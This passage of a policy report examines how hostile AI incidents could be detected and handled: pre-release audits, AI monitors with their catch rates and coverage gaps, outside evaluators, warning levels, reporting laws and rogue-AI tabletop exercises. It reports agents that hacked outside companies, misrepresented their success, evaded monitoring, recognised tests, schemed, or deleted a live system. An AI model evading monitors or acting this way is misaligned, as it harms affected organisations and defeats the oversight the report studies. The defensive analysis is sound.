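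CNAS says its design needs no secret monitoring or back doors. A chip's owner could prove how much computing a job used without revealing the data, and the controls would apply mainly to data-centre chips, not to most home computers. This answers the privacy objection well, but it doesn't settle who should be able to disable the chips. Other countries may not want to buy computers that the US government can turn off. CNAS warns that broad export controls could push foreign customers away from American chips, and remote licences might well do the same.

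### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model and then run, modify or inspect it, as RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) explains. This helps independent researchers study how models fail, but it also means the developer can never recall the model. RAND excludes open-weight models from its security levels because guarding one copy is pointless when everyone can get another.

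In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed models on the market and further behind leading developers' unreleased models. If this gap persists, securing a closed model's weights delays the spread of its abilities by months, unless governments and developers agree to keep the most dangerous models closed.

Those months are still valuable because defenders can use a closed model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have anything as good. Nevo said in July 2026 that models able to carry out an entire cyberattack without a skilled person directing them could become widely available within a year.

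If an open-weight model became hostile, responders would have no single developer to call and no central set of computers to shut down. They could restrict access to large clusters, but smaller open models run on hardware that nobody tracks. Developers have the best chance to prevent such an emergency before release, when they can test the model and decide not to publish it. RAND recommends basing that decision on whether the risks justify controlling access to the weights. The companies making this decision for the most capable open models are mostly Chinese.

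### The case for calling AI critical infrastructure

ARI wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, a status that power and water already have. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed four tests for new sectors:

- The sector's assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disruption would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health and safety.
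- Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage the risks.
- The sector would benefit from the coordination that comes with the status.

ARI argues that AI passes all four. Government agencies, banks and the armed forces depend on a handful of models, so one compromised model could affect many services at once. In a supply-chain attack in July 2025, someone inserted malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

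Designation would give the sector a lead federal agency and subject it to incident reporting under a 2022 law. That agency would help develop industry-wide security standards and identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to AI and share what they could with companies. ARI also wants Congress to have CISA set up a task force to audit data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards.

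When the government renewed its list of sectors in 2024, it declined to add two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. ARI replies that AI has distinctive risks, such as stolen weights and poisoned training data, and no regulator equipped to handle them. This answers the objection to the bioeconomy better than the objection to space, because ARI's own case rests on AI being deeply embedded in other sectors. It may be easier to make frontier AI a special part of the existing information technology sector, as Anthropic's older statement *Frontier Model Security* suggests.

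ARI is mainly concerned with protecting AI from foreign attackers, but its reporting proposals could also help when an AI is the attacker. If an agency had received prompt reports from both OpenAI and Hugging Face in July, it might have connected the two incidents sooner than the companies did.

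## Detecting a hostile AI system and raising the alarm

The first warning of a hostile AI could come from tests before a model's release, monitoring by the company that runs it, outside evaluators, members of the public or intelligence agencies. Developers run most of the tests and monitoring. They can observe their models more closely than anyone else, but they also have the most to lose if an alarm stops their work.

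### Tests before release

Before releasing a model, a frontier developer audits it. People and AI auditors put the model in many situations, some of which tempt it to misbehave, and examine what it does. The developer can act on a warning at this stage with little disruption because no customer depends on the model yet.

Anthropic tests its audits by deliberately making models misbehave and seeing whether the auditors notice. Its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview describes an exercise in which a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that the company had trained to undermine it, without wrongly flagging either of two normal ones. An automated audit without human help found the odd behaviour in seven of ten models instructed to behave oddly. But a more recent audit missed a deliberately misaligned model, which misbehaved in conditions that could plausibly arise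 in real use but had not yet arisen in Anthropic's own use. The company's monitoring did detect the behaviour when it occurred.

Audits have missed unplanned misalignment too. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that after Anthropic's models hacked outsiders, the company wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later revised that explanation. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, similar to what OpenAI's agents faced in ExploitGym.

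A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, as the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) points out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay written in a personal capacity, that it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test reflects good behaviour or training that merely taught the model to score well. A model that passes an audit therefore still has to be monitored, because passing is only weak evidence of safety, even though failing is strong evidence of danger.

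### Monitoring inside companies

Developers typically use one AI model to monitor another. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the monitor reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them. Some monitors can block an action before it happens. Anthropic relies mainly on monitors that review the record afterwards. This approach suits cases where people can reverse the damage, but it cannot prevent the first harmful act.

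In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes an AI supervisor that checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands Anthropic's coding agent produced for more than 90% of employees. The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model discarded common false alarms, and software summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

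In pilot tests, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks that Anthropic had simulated, and 98% and 100% of the attacks in two smaller sets from outside researchers. It also caught all five real sessions that staff had edited to include malicious actions. These tests did not include the second model, which could have discarded some of the correct flags.

By April, Anthropic's monitoring covered most of its internal agent use, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. The tests had also become harder. On most test sets, the main monitor flagged between 87% and 100% of the bad transcripts and about 1% of ordinary traffic. On a few sets, it caught between a third and three-quarters of the bad transcripts. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found a strategy that the monitor almost never caught.

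Axios gives a much lower figure, which it attributes to the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic reportedly ran 40 specially designed attacks past its monitoring ten times each, and the monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. If this is right, it caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks in an average trial. These figures are less certain than the others because they don't appear in the report's monitoring appendix. They could still be compatible with the higher figures, because a catch rate depends heavily on how hard the testers try.

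Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The first monitor flagged both deletions, but the later stages did not forward either alert to a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrated on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. In a small trial, the second stage forwarded four of five planted attacks.

Monitors also miss attacks in activity they don't cover. Anthropic's April system did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, a gap similar to the one that hid the ExploitGym agents from OpenAI's monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks while it built a monitor for that training, and extended monitoring to most other internal agent use. METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could examine only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal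 agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If attacks were spread evenly over the traffic, a monitor that caught 90% of the attacks in the traffic it examined would catch only about 68% of all attacks with 75% coverage.

Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring relies significantly on models not knowing the monitoring's weaknesses. That may have been reasonable for Mythos Preview, which did not identify the most important weaknesses when asked to guess, but it is a poor defence against a system much better at finding flaws. In December 2026, AISI reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in the models it tested before release.

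### Why most alarms are false

A monitor with the catch rates above could still raise mostly false alarms, because hostile sessions are rare. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions, 10 of them hostile, and a monitor flags 90% of hostile sessions and 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 9 hostile sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 will be real.

More generally, let p be the share of sessions that are hostile, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then:

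pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When hostile sessions are very rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add one real alarm to the 10,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about nine harmless sessions in the million.

A second check helps a great deal. Suppose it removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 80% of the real ones, roughly as Anthropic's second stage did. That leaves 500 false alarms and about 7 real ones, so about one in 70 is real. If human investigators then clear 99% of the remaining false alarms and confirm 90% of the real ones, 5 false alarms and 6 or 7 real ones remain. A confirmed alarm then has a slightly better than even chance of being right, but the checks together have missed three or four of the ten hostile sessions.

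This arithmetic holds only if the checks make different mistakes. Two similar AI models reading the same transcript may well make the same mistake, so the second check should use other evidence, such as server records or a call to the employee who started the session. Anthropic expects that a model that attacked would usually do so more than once, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it, but those chances help little if the monitors can't detect that kind of attack.

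The number of checks to wait for depends on how disruptive the response would be. A first alarm may justify pausing one session, but not shutting down a data centre that hospitals use. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alarm is workable only if earlier checks have removed most false alarms.

People usually respond to false alarms by paying less attention. Anthropic's coding agent often asks employees to approve a command before running it. The company found this review weak, probably because employees who almost never see a malicious command stop being careful.

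Ordinary misbehaviour by AI agents makes hostile behaviour harder to pick out. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that examines AI behaviour. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. At that rate, a perfect detector of monitor evasion would raise about 20,000 correct alarms per million sessions. Nearly all would concern an agent cutting corners on a programming task, and investigators would have to search them for any that were part of something worse.

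### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can test a developer's monitoring and challenge its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment it carried out with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment examined the risk that agents used inside those companies could start operating without their developers' control.

Anthropic published a risk report in August, covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues in the report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would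 probably limit much of the harm if it had.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), agreed with the rating but not with much of the reasoning. The reviewers judged that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version of the report.

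Reassurance based on models' limited abilities will not hold as models improve. If METR is right, Anthropic's monitoring has not yet had to detect the kind of opponent it is most needed for, and nobody can assume it will be ready when one appears. METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions during publication.

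METR had extensive access to private data for another part of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A developer and an evaluator can therefore look at much the same evidence and disagree about whether an alarm should have gone off, which is a good reason not to leave such a threshold entirely to the developer.

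Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that evaluators need to understand its systems as well as it does, and should not hold shares in the company. But a periodic assessment will not catch an attack that starts and ends between visits. Cotra thinks the more basic problem is that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check their conclusions.

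### Incidents that the public can see

Users sometimes discover misbehaviour that a developer has missed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in London, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that searches for such cases in public posts. This is a form of open-source intelligence, the practice of drawing conclusions from information anyone can obtain.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, and of related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. Their software searched X for posts that combined terms for AI and scheming and included either a screenshot or a link to a shared chat. It screened out unsuitable posts and scored the rest from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence. They counted a case as an incident if it scored at least 5, and counted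 several posts about the same event only once.

The researchers identified 698 incidents in more than 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents was 4.9 times higher in the last month than in the first. Posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so greater interest in the subject does not explain the whole increase. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but AI systems did real harm in many of them.

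The fivefold rise is good evidence that users encountered more incidents, but weaker evidence that AI became more prone to scheme, because people also gave agents more work during those months. To separate greater use from a greater tendency to scheme, researchers would need to know the number of sessions, as Zhang did for a much smaller sample. People can also fake screenshots, though not links to shared chats.

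The number of reported loss-of-control incidents seems to have kept rising. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an automatically generated summary, puts it at more than 300 in July, nearly double June's figure. News of the Hugging Face attack broke in July and may have encouraged people to look for similar behaviour and post about it.

CLTR's approach is faster than ordinary incident databases, which draw heavily on news reports and can take days or months to add a case. Posts can reveal a problem within minutes. But they cover only what users notice and choose to share, so the approach will miss a system that deceives its users. It will also miss most incidents inside a company's own research systems, where the July attack began.

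*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) looked for other public traces. It drew on 14 interviews with specialists in AI, cybersecurity and investigations to identify 12, and rated each for feasibility and value. User transcripts rated highly on both, as did work far more thorough than an agent's task requires and great sophistication applied to a trivial goal. Unexpected copies or connections across computer networks would also be valuable evidence, but outsiders can rarely see them without a regulator's help.

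The researchers consider two kinds of threat: an agent that escapes and gathers resources, and an agent that an institution has deployed legitimately but that gradually goes beyond its role. They recommend starting with the second, because it requires no new abilities. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided to delete and rebuild a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Spending records and regulatory filings might reveal that an institution is handing more decisions to AI than it intended, but they would not have revealed that deletion in time to stop it.

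### Intelligence agencies and warning levels

Intelligence agencies can collect evidence that is not public. The specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed were most confident in monitoring network traffic to the companies that run AI models for customers, because an agent that depends on a frontier model has to contact one of a few large providers each time it reasons. This monitoring is close to signals intelligence, the interception of communications. Financial intelligence could reveal unusual bills or purchases of computing power. No institution combines these sources to look for loss of control.

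Traffic monitoring works best against an agent that rents access to a model from a provider, because an agent running a stolen or open-weight model on its own machines does not need to contact one. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as AI moves onto local computers, and that public sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Even when an agency can see the traffic, it may look much like that of a busy legitimate customer.

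Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a way of combining evidence from many sources. It adapts indications and warning, a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats such as preparations for an attack. Analysts first decide which behaviours would suggest that danger is growing. These are the indicators, and the institute, a US think tank, lists seven:

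- scheming
- manipulation of people
- deception
- resistance to shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing an unintended goal that happened to succeed in training
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

Analysts then look for documented cases of each indicator. An indicator becomes an indication once there is evidence that it has occurred. Finally, analysts assess where the indications appear and how serious they are, assign a warning level, and choose safeguards to match.

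| Level | What analysts have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm |
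| 5 | People have fundamentally lost control, corrections fail and harm occurs at scale |

The method is useful because officials can agree on the levels before a crisis and then argue about evidence instead of definitions. But the levels need work. The Hugging Face attack suggests Level 1 because it began in a controlled test, and Level 4 because it measurably harmed another company and arguably combined several indicators. The levels also describe the general state of AI, so they suit monthly briefings better than an attack that unfolds in hours. The institute left specific countermeasures to later publications, but officials need to know what to do differently when the level rises from 3 to 4.

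### Who has to report, and how soon

Laws can require developers to pass on warnings they might prefer to keep private. California's SB 53, the first US law on frontier AI safety, gives developers and the public a way to report potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act includes reporting duties.

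| Law | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved |

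New York's standard reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, though California requires faster reporting when lives are in immediate danger. For general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that even two days is too slow, because emergency responders may need the information within hours or minutes.

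Shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference in July, because the delay came before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. Reports of near misses might have helped more. If an agency had heard in May or June about agents reaching the internet without permission, it could have asked OpenAI why the tests were continuing.

The laws require few such reports. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack would probably not have qualified on that ground. Deception that undermines a developer's controls can also count, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These limits spare the state thousands of trivial reports but also exclude much of the early evidence a warning system needs.

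Members of Congress have had to ask for some of that evidence. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Representative Casar asked whether the company had disclosed three security incidents to any government body, affected party or the public. The office also asked whether Anthropic, which had reviewed 141,006 test runs, could now confirm that there were no other incidents.

### When an incident becomes an emergency

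People who receive a timely report must still be able to interpret it. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks differed on how to raise an alarm, and governments had no common way to analyse the risk. Experts did not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best.

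Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Developers would set out who must act as an incident becomes more serious, and rehearse the response. Governments would consider mandatory reporting, protect employees who disclose risks, and help countries share warnings.

Agreeing on a threshold is difficult because the clearest measures, such as deaths and financial losses, come late. Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and loss of control at $1.4 billion in losses, but by then responders have missed their best chance to intervene. An agent's behaviour can give an earlier warning, but with many more false alarms. A threshold would therefore have to account for both the possible harm and the strength of the evidence. For instance, two independent signs that an agent was copying itself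 to outside machines could be enough to bring in a national response team before anyone had been hurt, while a single alarm from an AI monitor would go only to the company's security staff.

Calling in that team would not require a shutdown. Proposed powers to order a shutdown need a higher threshold, because the order could do great harm. Without an agreed lower threshold for calling in the team, whoever is on call at the developer decides whether anyone outside hears about the problem.

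## What officials lacked in rehearsals of a rogue AI attack

No senior official has yet faced a hostile AI emergency on a national scale, so the best evidence of how they might cope comes from tabletop exercises, in which people talk through their decisions in a fictional crisis. The most relevant is Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that many players thought that current US capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had spread as widely as in the scenario.

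### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a security crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In each of two turns, an expert briefed the players, who discussed options from their fictional staffs and recommended to the president what to do. The scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026, with technology and world politics much as they were at the time of the exercise.

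In turn 1, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players consider shutting down digital systems and taking military action against the suspected states.

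Turn 2 takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
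| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players came from the government side, and 11 of them played in the fourth run. RAND invited officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies.

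### Why the response depended on the attacker

In every run, players debated who had launched the attack and whether China was involved. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war, which would call for a forceful response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The players had to choose between these responses because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for deep cooperation.

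Blaming the wrong attacker could be disastrous. If officials blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, they might start a war with the country whose help they most needed, while the agents kept spreading. They might also mistake a Chinese attack for the work of a rogue AI and tell China which networks they were about to lock down. Misplaced cooperation is probably easier to correct, since a government can break off talks faster than it can undo a mobilisation. That is a reason to delay military action while the evidence is thin, though waiting would help China if it had attacked to slow an American response over Taiwan.

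However, the players also feared further attacks, and said that not knowing what might come next would incline them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures.

They also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible. They named stronger cyber defences for critical infrastructure and for military command and communications, isolation of data centres that might be compromised, and plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, but that is true only in the sense that the steps don't depend on who the attacker is. Isolating a data centre could still cut off a hospital, and officials would first have to know which data centres to isolate. Strong defences take months or years to build, so the list is more useful for preparing for an attack than for responding on the first day.

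Even the confirmation in turn 2 does not rule out state involvement, since a military hacking unit, for example, could have released the AI agent and then lost control of it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a framework that divides the attribution of an AI-initiated cyber operation into three levels: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. A finding at one level does not settle the others. At the command level, an operation can be attributed to a commander who did not order an attack, if the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use.

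By that standard, a state could be responsible for rogue agents that nobody had told to attack. This would be the hardest case politically, because Washington would need help from the government it was blaming. Robot Insurgency did not include this case, although its players asked for ways to identify an agent's origin and owner and to distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack. *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology that came closer. It starts with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI developer and later adds signs of foreign interference.

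The week between RAND's two turns now looks like a realistic, or even optimistic, estimate of how long attribution takes. Tracing the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI also took a week, even though those agents made little effort to deceive anyone. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The paper calls for a protocol that would let victims use evidence of an agent's activity to send a request to the company responsible for it. The company would match the request to a session and an account in its own logs, and could then stop the agent or warn the customer running it.

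Such a protocol might have saved days in July. It would do little against a stolen or open-weight model running on an attacker's own machines, because no company would have the logs.

### What the players could not do

Players wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, to trace it and develop countermeasures. They discussed capturing copies of the model to study. But the people with the right skills mostly work for AI companies, and much of the evidence would be on private networks that the government cannot freely inspect. Players were unsure whether the government should build its own team or arrange to call on the companies' experts. Using the companies' experts would be quicker to set up, but the company that best understands the model may also be the one that lost control of it.

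In turn 2 the players also wanted to know what the agents were after and how to communicate with them. Officials in a real attack probably would not get quick answers. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack remained unsure of the agents' motives even though they had access to the agents' written reasoning. Officials facing a hostile AI on unknown servers might not have that access.

Every group wanted to shut down only the infected or vulnerable machines, but doubted that the government could. Officials would need to know which robots, vehicles and control systems were in use, and be able to reach the companies that make and run them, including manufacturers abroad. They would also need an off switch that still worked after an attacker had taken over a machine's software, so some players suggested building physical switches into the machines.

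In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights when discussing shutdown switches in many products. The security concern is serious, because an attacker who controlled a remote switch could stop every ambulance of a particular make. A switch that works only by hand avoids this danger, but someone has to reach each machine to use it.

Players also had no list of what to disconnect first. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors, which cover whole industries and are little help in choosing, for example, which water plant to take offline. They could not estimate the social and economic side effects of the emergency measures they were considering either. Without such estimates, a committee cannot tell whether a shutdown would do more harm than the attack.

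Only one group raised the possibility that the agents had already compromised the telephone and internet networks that officials would use to organise the response. This problem deserves more attention, because in turn 2 every group recommended measures that required large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. Most of those measures would be hard to carry out if officials could not trust their own communications. Every group also wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care.

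All four groups wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how. They also worried that hostile states would take advantage of the crisis and asked for ways to deter them.

Finally, the players wanted a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They thought the United States hadn't done the thinking or built the capabilities that such a plan requires. Britain was still at an early stage in October 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

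Some parts of such a plan would conflict. Players in every run wanted AI research to continue during the crisis so that defenders could use AI, but defensive AI needs data centres, which officials might be isolating to stop the agents. The plan would have to reserve some computers for the defenders and specify how to check that those computers were not compromised.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither agreed on what civilians should do. Some players thought the threat might justify asking people to destroy dangerous robots. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck machines the response depended on.

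### How far to trust the results

The players' uncertainty is only moderate evidence of what the country lacks. The departments RAND lists do not include Homeland Security or Energy, and the outside analysts came from universities and think tanks. An engineer who runs a power network might have known how to take a plant offline safely. Real principals would have large staffs to ask, although in a fast-moving attack they might not have time to wait for answers.

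RAND's researchers also wrote the scenario, and deliberately emphasised loss of control. By turn 2 the agents have spread around the world regardless of what the players did in turn 1, so some of the players' pessimism came from the scenario itself. The researchers made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. RAND analysts then used their observations and notes to decide which issues had mattered most, so the findings depend on their judgement as well as the players'.

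Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, says the series tests whether society can maintain control as AI speeds up events. Robot Insurgency could not test that or measure how well any response would work, because the agents did not react to the players' decisions. A targeted shutdown in turn 1 might have stopped them or made no difference. RAND plans further runs in which players may have some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution. Those runs could show whether a capability changes what officials decide, but not whether their decisions would succeed.

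The finding about attribution is the most reliable. Four quite different groups reached it, and it follows from the options, since a government cannot easily confront China while relying on its help.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses a different method and gives some support to the call for advance preparation. It rates 13 capabilities against a range of AI crises. Some loss-of-control scenarios require 12 of them at once, and the response fails if even one is missing. These scenarios also depend heavily on capabilities that a government cannot improvise, whereas existing institutions can absorb part of a biological or cyber crisis. The ratings are also judgements, so they do not confirm the players' view as the outcome of a real response would.

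In the same study, nine of the 13 capabilities are useful in global catastrophes that don't threaten human existence. The other four, all forms of containment, are needed only in existential scenarios. RAND's players wanted containment much sooner, after an attack that had killed 26 people. They had good reason, because containment may no longer be possible once a threat is clearly existential.

*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticises such rehearsals more broadly. Lawson argues that debates about cybersecurity have followed the same script for 30 years: experts treat a catastrophe as inevitable and assume that the public will panic, and the media then treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. Lawson was writing about AI companies' private planning, but the warning also applies to RAND's exercise. RAND invented the deaths in Los Angeles and the captured factories, and the players'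 alarm does not make such events more likely. The objection barely weakens the finding about attribution, which matters as long as officials might one day face a serious attack from an unknown source.

### Rehearsals published in 2026

The main exercises with results published in 2026 involve human attackers or accidents, not a hostile AI. The largest, also part of RAND's series, concerns the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, more than twice as many as in Robot Insurgency. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

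Exercises with European officials exposed several of the same gaps as Robot Insurgency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In turn 2, an open-weight competitor appeared with equal abilities and few safeguards, and the cabinets lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

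The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one. They could not decide what to protect first, since nobody had assessed how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed to govern a company it had backed, and damaging an asset it considered strategic. A government whose armed forces or public services depended on a rogue model's developer could face a similar conflict.

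These results partly answer the objection that analysts dominated RAND's groups, because all the European players were senior officials. But the exercises used the same RAND method, and the researchers again wrote the scenario. The officials did make some progress on public messaging. They found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

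Robot Insurgency had no opponent that adapted to the players' decisions. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise that had one. On 21 July 2026, CSIS had members of two US House committees play the American side in a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

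Each American move showed the agent where the defences were weak. The Americans first spread their tokens widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, the agent kept attacking the ports and also attacked the software and IT services that connect shippers with terminals. In the third move, it turned to undefended AI logistics tools and the data they used to schedule cargo.

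The disruption of three to five days comes from the game's rules and is not a forecast of how long real ports would be closed. The players also knew from the start who was attacking them. An exercise with both CSIS's adaptive opponent and RAND's unknown attacker would be a much harder rehearsal for a hostile AI emergency than either exercise was.

AI companies hold private rehearsals too. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are working through the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They expect it to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focuses on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi reports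 no results from any of the exercises.

The US government has been secretive as well. In June 2024, CISA held its first exercise with companies on AI security incidents. The session lasted four hours and, according to SecurityWeek, brought together more than 50 experts. CISA did not disclose what incident they simulated, which is standard practice according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Some secrecy is sensible, because an attacker could learn from a detailed account which defences fail. But a general list of what the players lacked, like the one RAND published, would be of little help to an attacker and could help other governments find the same gaps before a real attack.

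## Government emergency plans and the power to order a shutdown

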